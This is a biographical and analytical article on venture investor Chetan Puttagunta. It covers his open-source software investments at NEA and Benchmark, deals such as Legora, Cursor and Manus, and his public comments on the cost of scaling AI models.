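# Chetan Puttagunta: his career in enterprise software investing and his public comments on the cost of AI models

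## Education and the years at NEA: investing in open-source software

Chetan Puttagunta is an American venture capitalist who invests in enterprise software, the programs businesses buy to run their operations. He has been a general partner at Benchmark, a small venture firm, since July 2018. Before that he spent seven years at New Enterprise Associates (NEA), a much larger firm, where he worked on investments in the database company MongoDB, the integration company MuleSoft and the search company Elastic. All three grew out of open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change under a public licence. Since December 2024 he has also spoken publicly about what AI models cost to build and run.

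### How venture capital works

A venture capital firm raises a fixed pool of money, called a fund, from outside investors such as pension funds and university endowments, and uses it to buy stakes in young companies over a few years. The firm's senior members, called general partners, choose the investments and usually sit on the companies' boards. Most start-ups return little or nothing, so a fund's results depend on the few that grow very large.

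Companies sell these stakes in rounds, starting with the seed round and Series A and continuing through Series B, C and so on as the company grows. If the company does well, the share price rises too. Investors in MuleSoft's Series E paid $3.12 a share in early 2013, and Series F cost $6.53 a year later, according to MuleSoft's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2017), the draft prospectus for its stock market listing. Investors also bargain for rights. The most valuable is a board seat, because directors hire and fire the chief executive and vote on any sale of the company. Investors who join in a late round often don't get a seat.

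A venture firm gets its money back only when a company it has funded is sold to a larger one or lists its shares on a stock exchange. Sales are more common. By October 2016, NEA had raised nearly $17 billion since its founding and reported more than 200 listings and more than 320 acquisitions among its companies (NEA, 2016).

### From Stanford to NEA

Puttagunta earned a degree in electrical engineering from Stanford in 2007. He worked in technology investment banking at Houlihan Lokey and then joined the leveraged buyout group of H.I.G. Capital, according to his entry in Elastic's *Board members*. In a leveraged buyout, the buyer acquires a whole established company, largely with borrowed money, and relies on the company's existing cash flow to repay the debt. Venture investors instead back start-ups, which seldom have such cash flow.

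In 2018, Puttagunta told SaaStr, a podcast about subscription software, that he had met the NEA partners around 2009 and joined them in 2011. NEA made him a general partner in October 2016. Its announcement listed thirteen companies he had invested in, and at least five were built on open-source code: MongoDB, MuleSoft, Elastic, Acquia (which sells hosting and tools for the Drupal website system) and Sentry (which tracks errors in other people's software).

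### Charging for free code

Puttagunta told SaaStr that when he started in 2011, venture capitalists doubted that open-source technology, which anyone can download and run for free, could support a company with revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Red Hat, which sells a supported version of the Linux operating system, was the only big example of such a company. Larger firms had bought the database company MySQL and the programming-tools company SpringSource before it was clear how big either could have grown on its own.

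Puttagunta said that twenty or thirty years earlier, a chief information officer chose a company's software, and vendors sent salespeople to that officer. By 2018, he said, individual developers were choosing their own tools, even inside the largest companies. A developer with a problem would go to GitHub, the site where programmers share code, download an open-source project and try it. Puttagunta thought this more attractive than a free trial of a closed product, and he called open source "the only way" to reach most developers. That was too strong, because Twilio and Stripe had by then won large followings among developers with closed services that were easy to try. The weaker claim that free code is a good way to get a product to many users is much easier to defend.

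On this view the free code is a kind of marketing, and the company has to sell something else. It can sell support contracts, which cover help and guaranteed fixes, and perhaps training and consulting. It can also hold back some features, typically the security and management tools that large organisations need, and license a fuller edition for customers to run on their own machines. Or it can host the software and rent it to customers as a service, so they don't have to install anything. Puttagunta named all of these, and said some companies start with professional services before moving to licences or hosting.

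The choice matters because the options have very different gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers). Consulting needs more consultants for every new client, whereas another copy of licensed software costs almost nothing to make.

He was willing to wait for revenue, up to a point. In open source, he said, "nobody pays for it for quite a while". When it was suggested that a customer's interest means nothing until the customer pays, he said he would completely disagree at the start of a company's life and absolutely agree five years in. He wanted founders to set milestones in advance, such as at 12, 18 and 24 months, because a team that changes its targets every quarter can avoid admitting that anything is wrong. How long a company could wait also depended, in his view, on the size of its contracts. A company selling to small businesses at $2,000 to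 $5,000 a year must quickly recover the cost of winning each customer. One that sells large contracts can wait longer, provided that customers stay and spend more in the second year. In the long term, he looked for positive cash flow and then profit.

He did not discuss the danger that would trouble these companies most. Under a permissive licence, a cloud provider such as Amazon may take the free code, run it on its own servers and sell access to it without owing the developers anything. The provider also already has the customers' accounts and billing details. Makers of open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run the same risk. The risk is greatest for hosting, which is the most convenient product for customers and therefore the one an open-source company would most like to sell without competition.

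### MongoDB

MongoDB is a database that stores each record as a document, a set of fields that can vary between records. Older relational databases keep records in tables with fixed columns, so a programmer must change the table before storing a new kind of information. In MongoDB, the programmer can just add the field.

In May 2012, NEA led a $42 million round in MongoDB, then called 10gen (10gen, 2012). At the time, the company sold support, training, consulting and an online management service. NEA also joined the $150 million round announced in October 2013 (MongoDB, 2013) and the $80 million round of December 2014, which brought the total raised to $311 million (MongoDB, 2015). NEA invested only about $5 million in that last round.

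According to MongoDB's draft prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2017), the company released its free edition, Community Server, in 2009 and added a paid edition with extra security and management features in 2013. In June 2016 it launched Atlas, a hosted version of the free edition. By the time of the filing, users had downloaded Community Server more than 30 million times, and the company had a little over 4,300 customers. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one developer may download many copies, but clearly very few users paid.

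In the year to January 2017, MongoDB's subscriptions brought in $91.2 million and cost $19.4 million to deliver, a gross margin of 79%. Consulting and training brought in $10.1 million and cost $10.5 million, so MongoDB lost money on them even before counting what it spent on salespeople and engineers. The difference is a strong argument for treating services as a temporary part of the business.

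Developers may have introduced MongoDB's free software to large companies, but the same accounts show that it took salespeople to get those companies to pay for it. MongoDB spent $78.6 million on sales and marketing that year, more than three quarters of its $101.4 million in revenue, and made a net loss of $86.7 million. In the following six months, 92% of subscription revenue came from about 1,350 customers that its sales force and resellers had signed up.

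MongoDB listed on Nasdaq in October 2017. That July, NEA had held 7.2% of the shares, compared with 16.9% for the venture firm Sequoia. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, approved of MongoDB's move from services towards the cloud but questioned whether the company could keep growing as fast. Growth did slow from that year's 55%, but revenue passed $2 billion in the year to January 2025.

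The prospectus also warned that others might sell services around open-source databases, "including ours", and named the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft as competitors. MongoDB had some protection because it owned its code outright and its licence, the AGPL, required anyone who distributed a modified version to publish the changes on the same terms. A year after listing, the company decided that this was not enough and wrote a stricter licence, which requires anyone who offers MongoDB as a service to publish the code of the entire service. Amazon responded in January 2019 with DocumentDB, its own database that accepts MongoDB's commands, which the new licence could not prevent because it covered only the use of MongoDB's code.

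### MuleSoft

A large company may keep its orders, bills and customer records in three separate systems. To show a salesperson all three on one screen, programmers traditionally wrote custom code to join the systems, then wrote more for the next application. MuleSoft's product gives each system a standard interface, called an API, that any later application can reuse. MuleSoft began as a commercial effort around Mule, an open-source program by the company's founder, Ross Mason (Michael, 2013, *Mulesoft Raises $37 Million for App Integration*).

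NEA led that $37 million round, which MuleSoft (2013) announced in April, and supplied $25 million of it, according to the prospectus. A year later, MuleSoft (2014) announced a $50 million round, which it credited jointly to NEA, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Meritech Capital Partners. NEA invested $13.5 million in that round. In May 2015, NEA joined a $128 million round led by Salesforce Ventures (MuleSoft, 2015), so Salesforce already held shares in MuleSoft before buying it. Revenue rose from $57.6 million in 2014 to $187.7 million in 2016, according to Fortune's *at last mulesoft files its ipo documents* (2017), while the annual loss stayed near or above $50 million.

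MuleSoft does not fit Puttagunta's account of how developers choose software very well. Its prospectus describes a sales force that targeted chief information officers and IT architects at the largest global organisations, which is the top-down selling he considered out of date. The company got its start from open-source code, but its revenue came from about 1,000 customers, more than 30 of which had contracts worth over $1 million a year.

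MuleSoft listed in New York in March 2017 at $17 a share and closed its first day at $24.75, according to SiliconANGLE's *MuleSoft kicks off 2017 enterprise tech IPOs with a 44 percent pop* (2017). At that price, the shares NEA had bought for $25 million in 2013 were worth about $198 million. On March 20, 2018, Salesforce agreed to buy the company for roughly $45 a share in cash and Salesforce stock. NEA's *Schedule 13D* (2018), a disclosure that American law requires of large shareholders, put its funds' holding at 16.1 million shares, about 12% of the total. The offer valued that holding at more than $700 million. NEA had paid $38.5 million for the roughly 10 million shares it bought in 2013 and 2014, and an unknown amount for the rest.

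Salesforce's official figure for its purchase of MuleSoft was an enterprise value of about $6.5 billion, which is the price of all the shares plus any debt, minus the cash MuleSoft held. Some sources give $6.8 billion, which is probably the price of the shares before subtracting the cash.

Later accounts give Puttagunta a more prominent role in these investments than documents from the time do. Benchmark (2018), announcing his arrival, credited him with leading the investments in both MuleSoft and MongoDB, and quoted founders and chief executives who called him "the MVP of our board". Acquired's *Early Stage and Enterprise Investing* (2019), a podcast episode with him, describes MongoDB as his first investment. But NEA partner Harry Weller spoke for the firm in 2012, and Scott Sandell did so in the 2013 MuleSoft announcement. Neither company's 2017 prospectus lists Puttagunta as a director.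 At MuleSoft, this was because the seats reserved for venture investors belonged to holders of Series A and Series B shares, and NEA first invested in Series E.

These accounts can all be true. Junior investors often find a company and do most of the work on a deal that a senior partner then announces, and Puttagunta was 26 in May 2012. Firms without a board seat often send an observer, who can speak at meetings but not vote. Benchmark was introducing a new partner and had good reason to describe his role generously, so its announcement doesn't prove that he had a vote on either board.

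### Elastic

His role with Elastic is much better documented. He discovered the company by downloading and using its product, according to Benchmark, whose partner Peter Fenton sat on Elastic's board with him and later recruited him. His own theory is that developers find software the same way.

The product, Elasticsearch, is a search engine that programmers build into their websites and applications. Companies also use it to search logs, the records that computer systems keep of their activity. Shay Banon became interested in search while trying to build a recipe app for his wife. He started writing Elasticsearch in 2009 and founded Elastic with three others in 2012. One of them, Steven Schuurman, had earlier co-founded SpringSource, which Puttagunta cited as one of the companies that sold too early to settle the question. NEA led Elastic's $70 million round in June 2014. Elastic went public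 in New York in October 2018, three months after Puttagunta left for Benchmark. Its shares were priced at $36 and closed the first day at $70. Puttagunta stayed on the board, and Elastic now lists him as both chairman and lead independent director, who heads the board members who do not work for the company.

Elastic's code carried the permissive Apache licence, and Amazon had been selling a hosted Elasticsearch service since 2015. Elastic sued in 2019 over Amazon's use of the Elasticsearch name. In January 2021 it stopped releasing new versions under the Apache licence and offered a choice of two stricter ones, one written by MongoDB and one of its own that forbids selling the software as a managed service. Amazon took the last version under the old terms and developed it into a separate free product, OpenSearch. The two companies settled the lawsuit in February 2022, after Amazon had renamed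 its service. In 2024 Elastic added the AGPL as a third option, which made its code open source again by the usual definition. Banon, then chief executive, had announced and defended the 2021 change of licence. Puttagunta was one of several directors, and no public account gives him a particular role in the decision.

Elastic kept growing despite the dispute, with revenue rising from $608 million in the year to April 2021 to about $1.48 billion in the year to April 2025. Nobody can say how much more it would have earned without OpenSearch, a competitor that began as Elastic's own code. By the test Puttagunta set in 2018, the outcome was still undecided, because Elastic made a net loss of about $108 million in the year to April 2025, its thirteenth year as a company.

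## Benchmark: a small equal partnership and what he has backed there

On July 9, 2018, Benchmark announced Puttagunta, then 32, as one of "seven equal partners", with the same authority, responsibility and ownership as the other six. Peter Fenton had recruited him from Elastic's board. Fenton had come to Benchmark the same way nearly 15 years earlier, when Kevin Harvey, one of the firm's founders, hired him after seeing him at work on a board they shared.

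### An equal partnership

Venture firms charge the outside investors in a fund an annual management fee, typically around 2% of the fund, and keep a share of any profit, typically around 20%, known as carried interest. At most firms, senior partners take the largest part of the carried interest and junior investors work their way up, as Puttagunta did at NEA, where he became a general partner after five years. Benchmark has no chief executive, and its partners have equal shares. A new partner therefore earns as much from a colleague's best investment as the colleague does, and has less reason to fight over credit for it.

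Fund size affects incentives too. A 2% annual fee brings in $60 million on a $3 billion fund, roughly the size NEA was raising in those years, and $8.5 million on a $425 million fund. Partners in the smaller fund depend much more on carried interest, which they receive only if the investments make money.

The drawback of a small partnership is that few people share the work. Benchmark takes pride in not hiring junior staff to find and support its investments, so the partners do that themselves. In 2026 RAISE Summit, a technology conference, listed Puttagunta as a director of 14 companies. If each board met only four times a year, he would have more than one board meeting a week on average.

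### What a small fund can buy

Benchmark kept its funds near $425 million for more than twenty years and took about 20% of each company, according to *Benchmark breaks its own rule with a $2bn raise* (Dina, 2026). In *VC*, a 2026 GTMnow podcast episode, Puttagunta put the fund size higher, at roughly $600 million, and said the firm's five partners each make about two investments a year, mostly in seed and Series A rounds.

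At that pace, the firm makes about 30 investments in three years. A $500 million fund spread over 30 companies has about $17 million for each. If the firm spent all of that on a 20% stake, the company could be worth at most about $83 million, including the new money. In practice the first cheque has to be smaller, because fees come out of the fund and the partners hold some money back for later rounds.

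A small fund is most restrictive in those later rounds. When a company sells new shares, existing shareholders own a smaller percentage unless they buy some of them. An investor who starts with 20% and sits out three rounds, each for 15% of the company, ends up with about 12%. Keeping the 20% through a $500 million round would cost $100 million, nearly a quarter of a $425 million fund. Dina thinks the size of the funds is probably also why Benchmark never backed OpenAI or Anthropic.

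Benchmark has now given up the limit. In June 2026 Dina, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the firm had closed a $750 million fund for early-stage investments and a $1.25 billion growth fund, its first, for later-stage companies. GTMnow calls the combined $2 billion a growth fund, which overstates the growth fund's size. Paul Irving, a partner at the venture firm behind the podcast, understood that the growth fund would back only five to seven companies. It could then invest roughly $180 million to $250 million in each, more than ten times the $17 million average.

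With that money Benchmark can keep its share of companies that raise very large rounds, or buy into ones it missed earlier. It also has a new conflict of interest. If the growth fund buys shares in a company that an older Benchmark fund already holds shares in, the same partners want a low price as buyers and a high one as existing shareholders. A 2% fee on $2 billion would also be $40 million a year for five partners, so their income would depend less on investment results. In 2018 the partners wrote that their job "does not scale". They have not added partners, but each now has far more money to invest.

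### What he has backed

The table shows the rounds in which Benchmark first invested in seven of the companies he has backed. The dates are when the rounds were announced or first reported in the press. The amounts are totals for each round, and Benchmark supplied only part of them.

| Company | Round | Date | Amount | Benchmark's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Treasury | Series A | 2020 | $10 million | Led |
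| Airbyte | Series A | May 2021 | $26 million | Led |
| LangChain | Seed | April 2023 | $10 million | Led |
| Legora (then Leya) | Seed | May 2024 | $10.5 million | Led |
| Cursor | Series B | January 2025 | $105 million | Took part |
| Reducto | Series A | April 2025 | $24.5 million | Led |
| Manus | Growth round | April 2025 | $75 million | Led |

The five seed and Series A rounds average about $16 million, so they fit comfortably within the old fund size. The Cursor and Manus rounds were much larger.

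**Data and developer tools.** Airbyte is the closest to his investments at NEA. A company that wants to analyse its sales, advertising and support records together must first copy them out of separate applications. Each application needs its own small program, called a connector, which tends to break when the application changes. Airbyte published its connectors as open-source code so users could write and repair them, and it sells hosting and a version with more features. It raised another $150 million at a $1.5 billion valuation in December 2021, seven months after Benchmark's round and near the top of that year's boom in software company valuations.

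LangChain began in 2022 as a free library of code for connecting language models to documents, databases and other programs. It makes money mainly from a separate product that records each step an AI application takes, so developers can find mistakes and test changes. In October 2025 it raised $125 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. Puttagunta told GTMnow that in 2024 everyone was building custom frameworks around models that weren't yet very capable, and he praised Legora's founders for betting that the models would improve. If that bet was right, developers should need less of the kind of framework that made LangChain popular. The testing product is safer, since developers still have to check what a better model does.

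**Financial and travel infrastructure.** Modern Treasury and Duffel both offer one standard interface to many incompatible systems, as MuleSoft did. Companies that move a lot of money, such as payroll services and marketplaces, send payments through Modern Treasury instead of writing separate code for each bank. Modern Treasury also matches every payment to the bank's records. Duffel lets travel sellers search for and book seats on many airlines through one connection. Benchmark had already invested in Duffel by October 2019, when Index Ventures led the company's $30 million Series B.

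Puttagunta's investments in AI applications at Benchmark include Reducto and Levelpath. Reducto turns scanned pages, tables and forms into text that a language model can use reliably. Levelpath makes software for corporate purchasing departments. Puttagunta had also backed its founders' earlier company, Scout RFP, a purchasing software company that Workday bought in 2019.

### Legora

Legora, a Swedish company, makes AI software that helps lawyers review and draft documents. Puttagunta and Fenton met its chief executive, Max Junestrand, in February 2024, when the company had five employees and was still in Y Combinator, a training programme for start-ups. Benchmark invested the next month.

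None of Legora's three founders was a lawyer. Puttagunta says they set up an office inside a law firm and spent well over a year watching and interviewing lawyers. They used what they learned to design trials of 30 to 90 days with agreed measures of success, and let the law firms keep whatever they built during the trial. Legora also employs "legal engineers", technically skilled lawyers who adapt the software to each firm. That may explain why customers like it, but such work is expensive, and MongoDB lost money on its consulting.

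Puttagunta said Legora's annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions, grew from $1 million to $100 million between its launch in October 2024 and the end of March 2026. That means it doubled more than once every three months, on average. As an investor and director, he has access to the figures and a strong interest in publicising them. ARR is a snapshot of contracts rather than audited revenue, and it doesn't show how much the company spent to win those contracts. Other investors evidently believed the growth, because Legora has since raised money at a valuation of about $5.6 billion, or 56 times that ARR.

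He got one detail wrong in saying that a direct competitor was already valued at $3 billion when Legora launched. The competitor was presumably Harvey, which was worth $1.5 billion at the time and reached $3 billion in February 2025. Legora was still far behind, though by less than he remembered.

Puttagunta is also a Legora customer. Benchmark and its outside law firms work together through the product, and he described reviewing a company's financing agreement there instead of exchanging emails. He therefore has direct experience of it, but a law firm that wants Benchmark's business has an obvious reason to adopt it.

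Legora's sales method differs from the one he praised in 2018, when he thought companies should reach developers through free downloads. He now expects much of the growth in AI software to come from salespeople who win large contracts and customers' trust.

### Cursor

Cursor, made by Anysphere, is a program for writing software with the help of AI models. Benchmark joined Anysphere's Series B alongside Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. RAISE Summit lists Cursor among Puttagunta's investments but does not list a board seat for him there. He deserves some credit for getting Benchmark into the company, but he did not lead the deal.

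In June 2026, days after its stock market listing, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Anysphere (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). The merger took effect on August 14 and valued Anysphere at $60 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*).

Press reports put Anysphere's valuation in the Series B at about $2.5 billion. The sale price is 24 times that, though the value of each share rose by less because Anysphere issued more shares in between. SpaceX paid entirely in its own stock, so Benchmark's final return depends on the price at which it or its fund's investors sell those shares. Benchmark has not disclosed how many shares it received.

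### Starcloud and data centres in space

Puttagunta also led Benchmark's investment in Starcloud, according to GTMnow. Starcloud wants to put data centres in orbit. He argued on the podcast that the United States can build only a limited number on the ground, and that AI companies will need computing capacity wherever they can get it.

Solar panels in a suitable orbit are in sunlight almost all the time, with no clouds or atmosphere in the way, and the operator needs neither land nor a grid connection. Cooling is harder, because heat can leave only as radiation in a vacuum, whereas on Earth air or water carries it away from the chips. A panel at room temperature radiates roughly 400 watts per square metre from each side. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, on the scale of the largest sites on Earth, would need at least 1.2 square kilometres of two-sided panels, before allowing for the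 heat they absorb from the Sun and the Earth. Hotter panels could be smaller, but the chips would have to tolerate the heat. The operator also has to launch all this equipment and cannot easily replace broken chips.

In November 2025, Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, and ran AI models on it. This showed that such a chip can work in orbit for a while, but gave little evidence about whether a large orbital data centre can compete on price, which depends mostly on launch costs. Puttagunta said the idea would have sounded outlandish five years earlier and now seemed "pretty realistic", but it is still unproven for data centres of useful size.

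### Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, such as researching a market or analysing financial data, with little supervision. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Puttagunta met the founders in Tokyo about a month before they launched Manus in March 2025.

In April, Benchmark led a $75 million round at a reported valuation of $500 million. The Chinese technology group Tencent and the venture firm HSG, formerly Sequoia's business in China, had invested earlier, according to Foreign Investment Watch. Benchmark's share of the round is not public. If it had supplied all $75 million, the investment would have taken up about 18% of a $425 million fund.

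Since January 2025, US rules have restricted American investment in certain Chinese technology. In a letter to the Treasury, senators said the rules aimed to keep American firms from helping China develop sensitive technologies, including AI (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Semafor reported that the Treasury had sent Benchmark an inquiry about Manus (*US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI*). Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital wrote that Benchmark's investment in Manus "makes zero sense". Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund wrote that Benchmark's partners were "def assets to China", but added that he was not calling them Chinese assets.

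Benchmark's lawyers argued that Manus built on existing models rather than training its own, according to BestHub's *U.S. Treasury Reviews Benchmark Capital's $75 Million Investment*. They also pointed out that the parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands, that its staff worked in several countries, including the United States and China, and that it kept its data outside China on Western companies' servers.

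The first argument is the strongest, because the rules for AI depend largely on a system's purpose and how much computation went into training it. The place of registration matters less, since the rules also consider where a company is run and who owns it. The critics' concern was broader than the text of the rules, so none of the arguments fully answers it. An American firm was giving money and advice to a talented team with close ties to China, and a team can learn a great deal about AI without training a model. No outcome of the Treasury's inquiry has become public.

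In the summer of 2025, Butterfly Effect closed its offices in China, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move as a way around the American restrictions.

Manus announced in December 2025 that it had passed $100 million in ARR eight months after launch, a figure Puttagunta repeats. Its customers found the website themselves and paid by card for the computing they used. That revenue can disappear faster than revenue from a law firm's annual contract, so Manus's ARR is less comparable with Legora's than it looks. Meta bought Manus on December 29 for more than $2 billion, at least four times the valuation in Benchmark's round.

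China's commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's acquisition of Manus in January 2026, and on April 27 the country's main economic planning agency ordered the companies to annul the deal, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). Meta maintained that the purchase was lawful.

Chinese regulators objected that Manus had moved abroad without China's approval, a practice critics call "Singapore-washing", according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026). So officials in Beijing and critics in Washington both still saw Manus as in some sense a Chinese company, even though the move had made it easier for Americans to own.

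According to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026), by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind the product down. Three early investors, HSG, Tencent and ZhenFund, were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, The Business Times reported in *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). On August 11, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data created since Meta's purchase.

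The sale no longer stands, although some biographies of Puttagunta still list Manus as "acquired by Meta". On October 8, Butterfly Effect announced it had raised more than $500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The reported valuation was $4 billion, twice the price of the planned buyback.

It is less clear what happened to Benchmark's money. The early investors had reportedly received their payments from Meta before China's order, and reports of the buyback and the October round do not name Benchmark among the buyers. If Meta recovered its money from the new owners, Benchmark may have kept its proceeds. In that case, Benchmark would have made about four times its investment in less than a year but missed the later rise in value. Neither Benchmark nor Meta has published the terms.

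## The cost of building an AI model, and how he came to discuss it in public

Puttagunta's early interviews were about building and selling software. He discussed the subject with SaaStr in 2018, Acquired in 2019, and Patrick O'Shaughnessy's investing podcast, Invest Like the Best, in 2020. He also started posting about software on Twitter in 2018, according to The Peel's *Benchmark’s Chetan Puttagunta on the Past, Present, & Future of Software* (2026).

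Puttagunta began to discuss AI models once they affected what he could invest in. O'Shaughnessy recalled a dinner around the end of 2022 at which Puttagunta told him that Benchmark had decided not to invest in companies that train models, because the first training run alone cost too much. Puttagunta had partly changed his mind by December 6, 2024, when he returned to O'Shaughnessy's podcast, *Invest Like the Best*, for the episode "Capital, Compute & AI Scaling". The other guest was Modest Proposal, an anonymous investor who manages a large pool of money in public markets. In his introduction, O'Shaughnessy suggested that AI might be at a turning point, with the leading laboratories reaching the limits of one way of improving their models and moving to another. On December 19, Puttagunta discussed the subject on CNBC, in a segment titled "Scaling vs. innovation: The AI paradigm shift".

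### Why bigger training runs seemed to disappoint

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are random at first. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Researchers had found that these errors fall predictably as developers add computation. Puttagunta's rule of thumb was that ten times the computation gives a distinct step up in ability. If computing prices stay the same, a developer who paid $10 million for one step will therefore pay $100 million for the next and $1 billion for the one after that.

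In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another lab, then told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. His view carried weight because he was perhaps the most influential advocate of scaling, as *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* pointed out that week. In December he told a research conference that pre-training as people knew it would end, since there is only one internet to train on (discussed in Bell, *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*).

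Normal Tech's *Is AI progress slowing down?* argued that the sudden change of mood was based on very little new information, and that people at the laboratories had their own interests in the stories they told. Puttagunta relied largely on those same people, and he presented the slowdown as a consensus among the laboratories rather than his own discovery.

### Running out of text

His argument began with a shortage of data. According to the English text of the conversation in Longport's *In the past six to eight weeks, the investment logic of AI*, he thought models had already been trained on practically all the world's written knowledge. He considered the remaining private and specialised collections too small to make much difference.

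The shortage matters because larger models need more text. Developers get the best results from a given amount of computation when they increase a model's size and its training text roughly in proportion. The computation depends on the product of the two, so using a hundred times as much computation calls for about ten times as much text. Meta had trained Llama 3.1, its main open-weight model of 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that year that the usable stock of public human text was around 300 trillion tokens and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. That stock is about 20 times Llama's training text, enough to support about 400 times its computation. Puttagunta was right that the supply was limited, but he put its end too early.

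Next, he said that synthetic data, which is text generated by models, had failed to sustain the gains from pre-training. There is good reason to expect trouble, because a model's output adds little to what it learned in training, and any mistakes pass into the next model. But synthetic data has turned out to be more useful than he suggested. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model partly on text that another model had reworded. Rewording adds no new facts, but it helps a model learn more from the existing ones. In one of Moonshot's tests, a model trained on ten different rewordings of a text answered about 29% of factual questions correctly, compared with 24% for a model trained ten times on the original.

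Later training runs gave mixed results. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet, and charged developers 30 times as much per word of input as for GPT-4o. The improvement was modest for the price, and OpenAI withdrew the model from its developer service within five months. That November, Google released Gemini 3, and Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited its large improvement to better pre-training as well as better training afterwards. Puttagunta had said on the podcast that nobody could be certain that gains from larger training runs wouldn't return, and Modest Proposal had added that everything they were saying might prove wrong in three months.

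### Spending more computation on the answer

Puttagunta said the laboratories were turning to test-time compute, the extra computation a model spends while answering. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or try several solutions in parallel while a separate verifier judges which are good. OpenAI had released an early version of o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. Sequoia Capital, summarising an interview with o1's researchers, said that combining the two kinds of computation might raise the limit of what AI could do.

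He was right about the change of direction. OpenAI announced a much stronger successor, o3, the day after his CNBC appearance, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. He also described the cost accurately. On the charts he had in mind, ability rises in a straight line against a logarithmic time axis, so each equal improvement takes about ten times as much thinking time as the last.

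He then said that this approach might stall too, because the search might run out of useful solutions or the verifier might not be able to tell good ones from bad. For example, suppose a model solves a hard problem on 5% of its independent attempts. The chance that at least one attempt is right is 40% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the verifier still has to pick out a right answer. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then in a thousand attempts it will accept about 45 right answers and 95 wrong ones, so only 32% of the accepted answers will be right. Another thousand attempts would not change that percentage. And if the model lacks a fact or idea that the problem requires, its chance of success may be zero however many attempts it makes.

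Much therefore depends on whether a task has a good verifier. A computer can run a program against a set of tests or check a formal proof line by line at almost no cost, but it has no comparable way to check a business plan. Normal Tech expected test-time compute to bring rapid gains for a while, but unpredictably and unevenly across fields. Models improved a great deal at programming. The developer and writer Simon Willison dates an "inflection point" to November 2025, after two laboratories had focused on improving their models' coding (Willison, in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*).

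Researchers have also improved the verifiers. A system called Weaver estimates how far to trust each of several unreliable verifiers and combines their outputs into a single score. With it, Meta's Llama 3.3 matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini, a later reasoning model, on reasoning and maths tasks, according to MLOps Community. By June 2026, test-time compute mattered so much that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that a benchmark score means little unless it accounts for how long the model was allowed to think (No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026)).

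Puttagunta expected researchers to solve these problems, and he never said that AI progress had stopped. So far the record supports his optimism more than his doubts. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record and ahead of that trend. The index doesn't separate gains from pre-training and gains from reasoning, but it would have shown a general plateau.

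### His later answer on a plateau

Brijesh Jeevarathnam, a partner at the investment firm Adams Street, later asked him whether models would keep improving for several years or level off. The conversation is undated but probably took place in the autumn of 2025, because Puttagunta said that Manus had recently disclosed annual revenue of about $90 million and that xAI had just released a free coding model. Manus disclosed the figure that August, and xAI released the model at the end of the same month.

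"I think it's very hard to know how the model layer will play out," he replied, according to Jeevarathnam in *A Conversation with Benchmark’s Chetan Puttagunta*. He thought developers might already have used up all the human-written data on the internet. He suggested that, for tasks such as analysis and memo writing, people might have to digest what models could already do before there was another jump. He said the models' coding, however, got better with each version.

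This was more cautious than his comments in December 2024, and it fits the evidence from that time better. It also matches the difference between tasks with good verifiers and tasks without them, although he attributed it to the supply of data. Any pause in other kinds of work was short, as the freelance projects discussed below show.

### What a billion-dollar run meant for Benchmark

Puttagunta's objection to model companies in 2022 was the cost of training. He said a start-up that already knew how to build a model might still need $1 billion for its first training run, and the run might fail. That would use up two Benchmark funds, which he rounded to $500 million each, or the money for about 60 companies.

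Even if training succeeds, the model might not make money for long. He called the rate at which models lose their value daunting, and said that distillation made them hard to defend. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, which can help a competitor catch up. If a model that cost $1 billion keeps its lead for a year, its owner has to earn about $2.7 million a day, after the cost of serving customers, to recover the training cost. By the end of that year, the owner also needs a new model, which will probably cost more.

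An early investor does not have to pay for the whole training run, so the sum is less decisive than it sounds. Anthropic's first large round, in 2021, raised $124 million. Benchmark's average of roughly $17 million per company would have bought about a seventh of that round, and later investors would have paid for the bigger runs. But Benchmark could not have kept its usual large stake through those later rounds.

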